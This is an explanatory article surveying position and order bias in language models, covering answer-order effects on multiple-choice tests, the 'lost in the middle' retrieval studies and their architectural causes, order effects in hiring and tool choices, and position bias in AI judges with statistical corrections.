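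The comparison with the untrained model also overstates the effect of training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the "before" figures come from direct answers and the "after" figures from chain-of-thought answers. Chain-of-thought prompting alone raised the untrained model's consistency from 68.9% to 74.3% on the MMLU sample and from 40.0% to 53.9% on GPQA. When both models used chain of thought, training added 7.6 points on the MMLU sample and 3.3 on GPQA. Consistent answers can also be wrong. The trained Llama model answered only 32.1% of GPQA questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%.

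Zheng, Yuan and colleagues then tested the trained Llama model by changing the labels and the order of the answers separately. On the MMLU sample, consistency was 83.8% when only the labels changed and 80.5% when only the order changed. Consistency was also lower with the order changed on the other two exams. The remaining bias therefore depends slightly more on position than on letter, the reverse of GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023.

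Unlike PriDe, the training needs questions with known answers. It also needs access to the weights and 40 generated answers per question in each pass through the data. Using all 24 orders of the options would take 192 answers per question, and on the MMLU sample it raised the share of questions with a correct majority answer only from 75% to 77%. Once trained, the model answers each question in a single run, while averaging over the cyclic orders takes four runs every time.

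## Long prompts: where the relevant document stands

Many programs answer questions by searching a collection of documents and pasting the passages they find into a model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model must then find the useful passage among thousands of tokens of other text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the position of that passage affects the answer.

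Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. Each prompt contained the answering paragraph and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages a search program ranked most relevant among those without the answer. They varied the position of the answering paragraph in the prompt and counted an output as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 20 documents and, for comparison, with no documents and with the answering paragraph alone.

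| Model | No documents | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Paragraph alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve with a position gap of 22 points. When the relevant paragraph was in tenth or fifteenth place, the model did worse than with no documents at all. LongChat-13B, an open model, mainly did better when the paragraph was near the beginning. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 and the open MPT-30B-Instruct had shallow curves, with gaps of 4.2 and 4.5 points. Even those gaps are hard to explain by chance. With fresh questions at every position, a model as accurate as Claude but with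 no position bias would show a gap above 3.7 points in only one test in twenty, and reusing the same questions lowers that threshold.

Liu and colleagues also checked some simpler explanations. Search results usually come in order of relevance, so the models might have learned to favor the first few. Shuffling the distractors and telling the models that the order was random only slightly flattened the curve. Using random Wikipedia passages as distractors raised accuracy, but the models still did worse when the relevant document was in the middle. A larger context window (the maximum amount of text a model accepts) made no difference, since the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed within 0.3 points of the ordinary one at every position. Instruction tuning can't be the whole cause either, because the base model MPT-30B had a similar curve, with a larger gap of nearly 10 points between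 its best and worst positions.

A simpler task tested finding a passage separately from understanding it. The models were given a random identifier and had to find its partner in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect throughout, but GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst. Its accuracy rose to 100% when the prompt gave the identifier before the list as well as after it. This is probably because these models process text from left to right, so a request placed only at the end cannot affect how they process the list. On the Wikipedia task, however, repeating the question before the documents hardly changed the results.

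### Causal masking and position encodings

All these models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers stored for each token with a weighted average over tokens in the text. A causal mask limits this average to the token itself and the ones before it, so that the model cannot use the next token while it is being trained to predict that token.

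A three-token text shows the consequence. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's content comes equally from the three inputs. The second layer averages all three tokens again, but by now the second token is half made up of the first, while the first still contains only itself. The first, second and third inputs therefore contribute 61%, 28% and 11% of the third token's content. After a third layer, they contribute 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token's share grows because its information reaches the end both directly and through every token in between, while the last token's information has only the direct path.

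Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$ that comes from input token $j$ at depth $t$. With a causal mask,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1, \qquad P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t \quad \text{for } 1 < j \le i$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. With enough layers, the first token supplies everything, whatever the text means. The proof covers networks that consist only of attention, with one attention head per layer and bounded weights.

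Position encodings, which give the model information about word order, can pull the other way. One type, ALiBi, subtracts $m$ times the distance between two tokens from their attention score, which favours nearby tokens. Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token at distance $x$ is then, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes by which information can travel that far through the layers, and the second penalizes distance. The product is largest at about $x^* = t/(e^m-1)$. With $m = 0.1$, the peak is 95 tokens back at depth 10 and 285 at depth 30. Rotary encoding, which the Qwen models use, has a similar but much weaker effect in their analysis.

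This formula has one peak and no dip, so it doesn't predict a U-shaped curve. In a prompt shorter than $x^*$, influence grows towards the beginning. Wu and colleagues' experiments agree with the formula. They trained small networks to look up a label among eight labelled items. When the correct item was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early items, and more so with more layers. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the correct item in the training data was always first or last. The theorem explains only the preference for the beginning, although MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), a news article on this work, credits the researchers with discovering the mechanism behind the neglect of the middle.

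The simplified networks lack residual connections, which add each layer's attention output to what the token already contained. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put them back by replacing the attention matrix $A$ with

$$R = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda A$$

where $I$ leaves every token as it is and $\lambda$ is the weight of attention. In the three-token example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%. The last token now keeps much of its own content, the first still gains from the mask, and the one in the middle has neither advantage.

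Herasimchyk and colleagues measured $\lambda$ at every layer of ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They then compared the predicted influence of each position with how strongly small changes to the input there affected the next-token prediction. The average distance between the two (0 is perfect agreement) was 0.62 when the predictions used attention alone and 0.09 when they included the measured weights. Changing the strength of attention inside six models also shifted the influence of early and late tokens in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. These results are good evidence that the architecture favours both ends. However, the main tests used texts of only 256 tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open whether the pattern of influence explains the loss of accuracy.

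*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) goes further and calls the effect structurally inevitable. Chowdhury found the U-shape in the gradients of Qwen2-0.5B before training, and the dip grew deeper relative to the end of the text over the first 100 training steps. A hundred steps are too few to show what full training does, and he himself proposes testing whether special training could remove the dip.

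Training data can also produce the U-shape. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, found that models favoured the beginning when trained on tasks requiring long-term recall, the end when trained on tasks weighted towards recent items, and both ends when trained on both. They compare this with people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best. Liu and colleagues' test of Flan-UL2, a model whose encoder reads the input in both directions, is consistent with both architecture and training playing a part. The gap between its best and worst positions was only 1.9 points on prompts within its training length of 2,048 tokens, but on longer prompts it again did worse when the relevant document was in the middle.

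### The same test on newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 design in the multi-document half of their study, using 20 documents, the same five positions and 500 questions per language. The table gives the position gaps, in points, for models without a thinking mode.

| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
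| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The average over all models and languages is 4.1 points. The chance calculation in the first section gives an average of 2.1 points for an unbiased model if the results at two positions correlate at 0.8. Li and colleagues did not report the correlation or test for significance. Chance alone would produce 4.1 points only if the correlation were about 0.27. Moving the document would then change the result on about 150 of the 500 questions without favouring any position, which seems unlikely for most of these models.

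If the correlation is 0.8, an unbiased model would show a gap above about 3.5 points in one test out of twenty. By chance, one or two of the 32 gaps would be that large, but 17 are. Li and colleagues also found that most models did better with the document at the beginning or end than in the middle, and chance would not favour the same positions across models. Some bias therefore probably remains, but mostly outside English. In English, only Qwen3-1.7B has a gap above the threshold, and the other seven models average 2.5 points, close to what chance would produce.

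Most of the apparent effect of model size comes from Qwen3-1.7B, as it did with the multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-V4 is far larger than Qwen3-8B but has the same average gap.

The drop from GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points to GPT-5.2's 2.1 in English also overstates the progress since 2023. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, while Liu and colleagues made their test harder by choosing passages that resembled an answer. Even on that test, Claude-1.3 had a gap of only 4.2 points.

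With thinking mode on, the accuracy of both DeepSeek models varied less with the relevant document's position. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In 25 of them the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, in 18 it had missed the most relevant one, and 22 had no clear explanation. These errors suggest that thinking helps the model compare documents in general. Because the sample contains only improvements, it can't show how often thinking made an answer worse.

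### Longer prompts and scattered evidence

The twenty short passages in the 2023 test came to about 2,900 tokens, and some models now accept a million. *HELMET* (Yen and colleagues, 2024) placed facts at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Most models did best with facts near the end, and in long prompts performance was often better in the middle than at the beginning. The pattern also varies with model size. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Llama 2, the 7B model favoured only the end, while the 13B and 70B models had the U-shaped curve, favouring both the beginning and the end. A small gap at 20 documents is therefore weak evidence of which part of a much longer prompt a model will miss.

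When a question needs several passages, the distance between them is a second variable. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy fell as distractors pushed the required facts further apart, according to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). In *DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents, accuracy also dropped substantially when the pages with the evidence were further apart, and this effect was clearer than that of the number of pages. But *DocScope* compared different questions rather than moving the evidence within one document, so the questions with scattered evidence may simply have been harder.

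Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, controlled where the evidence appeared in prompts of 10,000 to a million characters, the longest roughly 70 times the length of the 2023 prompts. Models had to answer questions and cite the lines that supported their answers. On questions that combine two planted facts, every leading model gave the right answer with the right lines at least 98% of the time at 10,000 characters. The facts were placed at random, so any decline in longer prompts would reflect length rather than position. Another test put the evidence at fixed depths. When it planted two relevant sentences, models often cited only part of the evidence, which a test that scores only the answer would miss.

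### Lists of topics

The tests so far mix a few relevant passages with distractors. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) instead studied lists in which every item deserves the same treatment. They asked a range of models to describe each topic in a list, then changed the order of the topics and compared the descriptions.

A topic's position in the prompt affected the structure and coherence of the models' writing, and some models reordered or omitted topics. The strength of the effect varied by model and topic. Some differences are reasonable, because a later description can refer back to an earlier one and skip what the reader already knows. That does not justify omitting a requested topic, which is easy to miss because the remaining text may read well. With a long list, it is safer to count the items or request each description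 separately.

### Reordering, redesign and retraining

The simplest correction is to put the most relevant documents where the model uses them best. Liu and colleagues suggested moving them towards the beginning or retrieving fewer documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends retrieving at least 20 passages, reranking them and keeping the best three to five. Reordering exploits the bias without removing it, so it helps less as the bias shrinks. A perfect ranking would have raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in the 2023 test by almost 15 points over its average for the five positions, but Claude-1.3's by only 2. GPT-5.2 could gain at most 2.1 points in the English test.

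Shortening the list of retrieved documents loses little accuracy when one passage is enough to answer the question. Going from 20 documents to 50 improved GPT-3.5-Turbo by about 1.5 points and Claude-1.3 by about 1. Banerjee and colleagues found that search returns at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it returns all of them, so shortening the list is riskier when the answer needs several facts. Cutting out the middle of a prompt is worse still. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that even if a model uses the middle poorly, the answer may be there, and the cut would remove it.

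The handbook also suggests having the model read each passage separately and then combine the results, which it claims eliminates position effects entirely. This is true of the separate readings, but the prompt that combines them must list the partial answers in some order, so position could matter again. The partial answers may also omit a fact that makes sense only alongside another passage.

Other methods use the model's own attention to decide which documents to move. Attention itself depends on position, so *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) estimates this bias for each prompt and corrects for it, but the correction was not enough to make a single round of sorting work.

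The evidence for changing the architecture is promising but indirect. Many models give a large share of their attention to the first token even when it carries no meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, who added a gate that lets an attention head output nothing. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. On a long-context test at 128,000 tokens, the model scored 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it.

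A higher total score doesn't show that accuracy became more even across positions. In Rizwan and colleagues' experiments, attention sinks and position bias changed independently. Their models had only about a million parameters and did not reproduce the published effect of the gate, so the result is weak evidence about large models, but it is still a reason to measure accuracy by position after such a change.

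Retraining addresses the bias more directly. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments anywhere in prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and reported much better use of the middle. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic questions about long texts, then placed the relevant document at the five positions from the 2023 test. Both models found it almost every time at every position. Versions of the same base models trained on other long-text data did worse as the document moved later, with accuracy falling to about 71% for one Llama version and 40% for one Qwen version. A harder test might still find a gap between positions in the LongCrafter models, because near-perfect accuracy on 20 documents leaves little room for one to show.

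*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed a larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, through further training on long texts. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first gave the correct answer an especially low probability when the evidence was 30 to 80% of the way through. The training substantially reduced this weakness. The architecture may favour the ends of a prompt from the outset, but these results are evidence against the claim that training cannot overcome that bias.

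## Hiring choices: which candidate is listed first

A choice between two job applicants usually has no answer key, so experimenters can use a swap test, rather than accuracy, to detect a position effect. They ask the model to compare the same two applicants twice, in opposite orders, and count how often the first-listed applicant wins. Each applicant comes first once, so a model that ignores order picks the first-listed applicant exactly half the time, even if one applicant is far better.

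In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) ran this test on three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They had GPT-4o-mini write résumés for four professions at four levels of quality, then asked each model to pick the stronger of two candidates from the same level. Because résumés carry other cues, such as names, the models also chose between paint colours for a child's room, again at four levels. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger and newer model, took only the colour test. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the models chose the first-listed option at temperature 1.

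| Model | Résumés: best | Good | Mediocre | Weak | Colours: ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | – | – | – | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Every model favoured the first of two excellent options and the second of two poor ones, though the models switched at different levels of quality. An overall average is therefore misleading. With equal numbers of "best" and "weak" pairs, GPT-4o-mini would choose the first option 50% of the time, as an unbiased model would, even though order determined practically every choice.

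When given three résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the middle one, picking it in 82 to 92% of comparisons in the three lower tiers. Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with an implicit standard from their training data, which would make them overrate the first of two good options and underrate the first of two bad ones. They did not test this idea, and they acknowledge that it doesn't readily explain a preference for the middle.

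Yin and colleagues deliberately picked closely matched options that didn't win in every order, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often order would matter in an ordinary pile of applications. When the researchers compared colours from neighbouring tiers, the models chose the higher-tier colour more often, so a large enough difference in quality can outweigh position.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent preferences

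When two candidates are equally good, an order effect only breaks the tie, and the employer loses nothing. If the model prefers one candidate but the order makes it choose the other, the employer gets the worse candidate by the model's standard. The two cases look the same at temperature 0, where the model picks the candidate in the same position each time.

Yin and colleagues separate them by raising the temperature. Let $P_T(a)$ be the share of choices that go to candidate $a$ at temperature $T$, with both orders equally common. The preference for $a$ over $b$ is

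- robust if $P_0(a) \approx 1$ and $P_1(a) > 0.5$,
- fragile if $P_0(a) \approx 0.5$ and $P_1(a) > 0.5$,

and the model is indifferent if $P_0(a) \approx 0.5$ and $P_1(a) = 0.5$.

The table below shows how often résumé X beats résumé Y in invented swap tests, calculated with the log-odds arithmetic from the first section. Whichever résumé comes first gains 0.5 in log-odds, and X's content gives it an advantage of 1, 0.2 or 0 over Y.

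| Preference for X | Content advantage | T = 0, X first | T = 0, X second | T = 1, X first | T = 1, X second | T = 1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 62% | 72% |
| Fragile | 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 67% | 43% | 55% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 100% | 0% | 62% | 38% | 50% |

In this example, a preference is robust when the content advantage is larger than the position bonus and fragile when it is smaller. The fragile and indifferent rows are identical at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the position bonus still shifts the result in each order, but it helps X in one order and Y in the other, and the remaining five points come from content.

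At temperature 0, all three models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour tier, so all twelve colour pairs looked like ties. Yin and colleagues then collected 600 choices per pair at temperature 1 and found a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve. In five of these, the preferred colour won only 54 to 56% of the time. The largest preference was Llama's for hot pink over burgundy, at 65%, although at temperature 0 Llama chose burgundy whenever it came second. For résumés, five of twelve pairs showed a significant preference, and the largest was again Llama's, at 66%.

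These results show that order can do more than break ties, but they don't show that the other pairs were ties. Four of the seven résumé pairs without a significant preference were judged by GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3 Haiku in tiers where one position won at least 99% of the time, even at temperature 1. When a model nearly always picks the second candidate, each résumé wins about half the time across both orders, however the model rates its content.

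An order bias that only breaks ties can still be unfair to applicants, even if it matters little to the employer. If the software lists applicants alphabetically, the same people win the ties every time. An applicant who loses to an equal because of a surname has reason to object, since a coin toss would have given both the same chance.

### When order looks like gender bias

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models 700 job descriptions from 70 professions, each with two synthetic CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. He presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time so that differences between the CVs could not favour either gender. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models significantly favoured the first-listed candidate, while Gemini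 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Google, favoured the second.

This nearly universal preference for the candidate listed first seems to conflict with the results of Yin and colleagues, whose models mostly favoured the one listed second. The quality of the CVs could explain the difference. Rozado had leading models write realistic professional CVs, which may resemble the "best" tier, but he did not vary their quality, so this explanation is a guess.

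An order effect this large can easily pass for discrimination. Take a model that ignores gender and picks the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. If a share $w$ of the pairs list the woman first, the model picks the woman with probability

$$0.635\,w + 0.365\,(1-w)$$

With $w = 0.5$ this is 50%. With $w = 0.75$ it is 56.8%, almost the same as the gender effect Rozado measured. If the man always comes first, women win 36.5% of the time and the same model appears strongly biased against them. An audit of real hiring decisions therefore needs to record the order in which the software listed candidates. Swapping the names prevents this problem because the woman then comes first in exactly half of the presentations.

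Labels can cause the same confusion. When Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B", A won 52.3% of the time. This could be mistaken for a slight preference for men, although the prompt no longer contained any gendered names. The gender difference disappeared once he alternated which gender got which label.

Individual names are another source of error. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, even though Yin and colleagues had picked common names to avoid ethnic associations. Their gender test used only four men's and four women's names, and they did not separate the effect of particular names from the effect of gender. Rozado drew from 110 first names of each gender, so a few names that a model strongly favored would matter much less.

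A strong order effect can also hide a gender effect. In mixed-gender pairs of weak résumés, GPT-4o-mini always picked the second candidate, so women won exactly 50% of the time. With good résumés, it picked the second candidate 77% of the time, and women won 67%. The even split for weak résumés is therefore no evidence of equal treatment. With the best résumés, Claude 3 Haiku had an order effect of only 55 to 45, while women won 71% of the time. That was the only combination of model and résumé tier in which gender had a larger effect than order.

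Overall, the favoured position won 92.8% of mixed-gender comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 84.3% for Claude 3 Haiku and 86.5% for Llama. (Yin and colleagues also give 72.3% for Llama, but that doesn't fit their results by tier, which average about 87%.) Women won about 56% of these comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 59% for Claude 3 Haiku and 61% for Llama.

The two effects were much closer in size in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a January report from the Manhattan Institute, a policy think tank. It extended the test to 24 kinds of decision and 20 models. In the twelve favourable decisions, such as a promotion, a mortgage or asylum, the models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time and women 56.4% of the time. Many of the models, but not all, favoured the first-listed person. In unfavourable decisions, such as a layoff, an eviction or a deportation, the order effect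 was much weaker or absent, and the models chose women 48.7% of the time.

Rozado swapped the names in this experiment but kept the documents in the same order, so the documents listed first could have been slightly better by luck. If he paired the documents at random, that luck would typically shift the first-place share by about two points over the 600 favourable pairs, even if all the models agreed on every pair. It could hardly explain all seven points. But for any single pair, the results don't show whether the model preferred the document or its position.

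The experiment also doesn't show why unfavourable decisions differ from favourable ones. The two kinds of decision used different documents, so the content of a police report or a poor performance review might matter as much as the prospect of harm. Asking the same models to pick the better and then the worse of the same two employees would separate these explanations.

### Choosing among equivalent tools

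Software agents, models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, face a similar choice when several companies offer the same service. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, with 100 requests per group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

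Tool bias is the total variation distance between how often the model chooses each tool and an even split. Position bias is the same distance, calculated for places on the list. With five options, both range from 0 to 0.8.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
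| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |

If all of DeepSeek's excess choices had gone to one place on the list, that place would have received about 70% of the calls instead of 20%. Order usually mattered little when one tool in a group dominated, and more when none did. The résumé example showed the same relation between content and position.

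Picking the first of five equally good tools breaks a tie, and the user may never notice, but the companies behind the tools will if they earn money for each call. Randomising the list spreads the position advantage evenly but doesn't reduce bias towards particular tools, which depends largely on their descriptions. When Blankenstein and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, Gemini's choices shifted by an average distance of 0.338. Some of this is reasonable, since it makes sense to pick a tool whose description fits the request. But the seven features the researchers measured, including this fit, explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each tool.

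Familiarity can also create a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens filled with details of one language-detection tool, and the tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came in the first third of training. Even at 12.8%, the tool had less than an equal share, so exposure is at most part of the explanation.

Their correction has a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that can handle the request, then picks one of them at random. Of the tools the model listed, 99.6% were suitable, but it listed only 88.6% of the suitable tools, and only 77% when there were just two suitable tools. The random draw doesn't help a company whose tool the model regularly leaves out. It also ignores speed, price and reliability, which a user might care about.

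### Random order, both orders or separate scores

Telling the model to disregard order is the easiest remedy, but it is not reliable. Columbia Business School describes a study by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which models favoured the first option even when the prompt explicitly addressed the order.

Listing the candidates in random order adds no expense, and over many decisions it stops the order from favouring one gender or people whose surnames come early in the alphabet. Each individual choice is still as unreliable as before. When a preference is fragile, the worse candidate is still chosen about half the time at temperature 0, depending on which order is drawn.

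Asking in both orders doubles the number of requests. Comparing every pair among 20 applicants takes 190 requests in one order and 380 in both. In return, the user learns which choices depend on order. If the same candidate wins twice, the preference is probably robust. If the winner changes, the user knows that the model has given no usable answer and can pass the pair to a person. Rozado recommends averaging over several random orders, but when a model always picks the same position, the average is a tie however many times the user asks. (With enough swapped pairs, a statistical model can also estimate the position effect and subtract it, a method used for AI judges.)

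Yin and colleagues propose raising the temperature to 1 and sampling repeatedly, which can break such a tie. With 600 samples per pair, the margin of error is about four points, but the 190 pairs would take 114,000 requests. If the provider reveals the next-token probabilities and the answer is a single token, one request in each order gives the same information, because draws at temperature 1 follow those probabilities. Both methods help mainly with close contests, where choosing the wrong candidate hurts the employer least, so a random draw may be good enough for those pairs.

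Scoring each candidate separately takes only 20 requests for 20 applicants and removes the order effect. It also seems to reduce gender bias. When Rozado had the models rate each CV alone from 1 to 10, women scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations. If the higher score always won, a gap of that size would give women at most about 54% of the choices, compared with 56.9% in direct comparisons. But well-matched candidates received nearly identical scores, so the user still needs a way to choose between them. Asking the model to compare tied candidates directly would bring back the order effect.

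None of these methods removes a preference for a particular name or gender, because the names stay the same in every order and every separate request. Hiding the names helps if the replacement labels are assigned at random. Reordering also does not remove the framing effect that occurs when the prompt describes one option as the status quo.

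## AI judges: position, length and self-preference

Comparing thousands of model answers by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model instead. In pairwise judging, a judge model reads a request and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Software combines these verdicts into a ranking of the systems that wrote the answers.

Small biases can change a ranking because the top systems are often nearly level. Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, runs a well-known leaderboard. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis by researchers at MIT and IBM Research that included an Arena dataset with 49,938 ratings from judge models. Removing nine of these ratings changed which model came first. The researchers searched for the most influential ratings,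 so nine random errors would rarely have this effect. A bias, however, shifts many verdicts in the same direction.

Developers also use judges' verdicts as training data. They can train a model on the answers a judge picked, or use the verdicts to train a reward model. The reward model scores single answers, and another model learns to write answers that score highly. If the judge prefers long answers, a model trained either way may learn to write them.

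Randomising the order of the answers keeps a judge's position bias from favouring one system, but it doesn't help with length bias, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

### Swap tests on recent judges

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, with both summaries in a pair written from the same article. Three judges compared every pair in both orders at temperature 0 and could answer only A, B or C (a tie).

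The counts of changed verdicts were published without the total number of pairs tested. That total must be the full 1,000, because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs and the training part of the data has only 800. The table gives the counts as percentages of 1,000.

| Judge | Second summary both times | First summary both times | Tie in one order only | Same verdict in both orders |
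|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 85.8 |

Haiku picked whichever summary came second in both orders almost twelve times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek "effectively position-invariant", which slightly overstates its consistency. It picked the second summary in both orders for 68 pairs and the first for 38, and coin tosses would split 106 pairs at least that unevenly only about 0.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that combining several judges makes their position effects cancel out, but that wouldn't work with these three judges because they all lean towards the second summary.

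Haiku behaved very differently in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), where it compared 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and gave the same verdict in 83.0% of them. The prompt in that study asked for a brief justification before the verdict, while the judges of the summaries gave only a letter. The texts also differed, so the prompt may not be the reason. (The discussion of prompt wording below covers rewording a judge's instructions.) Either way, a swap test on one task is a poor guide to the same judge's position bias on another.

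### The Bradley-Terry model with position and length

A swap test counts the verdicts that change. To estimate how strongly position affects a judge, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $i$ a quality $\theta_i$ and sets the log-odds that $a$ beats $b$ to $\theta_a - \theta_b$. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study a version with terms for length and position:

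$$P(a \text{ wins} \mid a \text{ shown first}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the length of answer $i$, and $c$ is the amount that one unit of length adds to the log-odds. The position term $\kappa$ is positive if the judge favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second.

Suppose a judge picks the first-shown answer 80% of the time when A is first and 60% of the time when B is first. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. If $q$ is A's advantage over B, then

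$$q + \kappa = 1.39, \qquad -q + \kappa = 0.41$$

Adding the equations and halving gives $\kappa = 0.90$. Subtracting and halving gives $q = 0.49$. Without the position term, the judge would prefer A with probability $\sigma(0.49)$, or 62%.

A simple average gives nearly the same result. A wins 80% of the time when shown first and 40% when shown second, so the average is 60%. The two methods differ more when position bias is stronger. If $\kappa = 3$ and $q = 1$, A wins 98% of the time when shown first and 12% when shown second. The average is then 55%, but the model gives 73%.

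Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that win probabilities averaged over both presentation orders generally don't fit a Bradley-Terry ranking. Suppose A leads B by 1 in log-odds and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. With a position term of 3, the averaged probabilities correspond to leads of 0.203, 0.203 and 0.537. In a Bradley-Terry ranking the first two leads would add up to the third, but they add up to 0.406, so no set of quality scores can reproduce all three.

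The statistical model assumes that position adds the same log-odds to every pair. The résumé tests contradict this, since the same language model favoured the first of two excellent candidates and the second of two weak ones. A single $\kappa$ is therefore an average over pairs with different biases, and correcting with it could make some verdicts worse.

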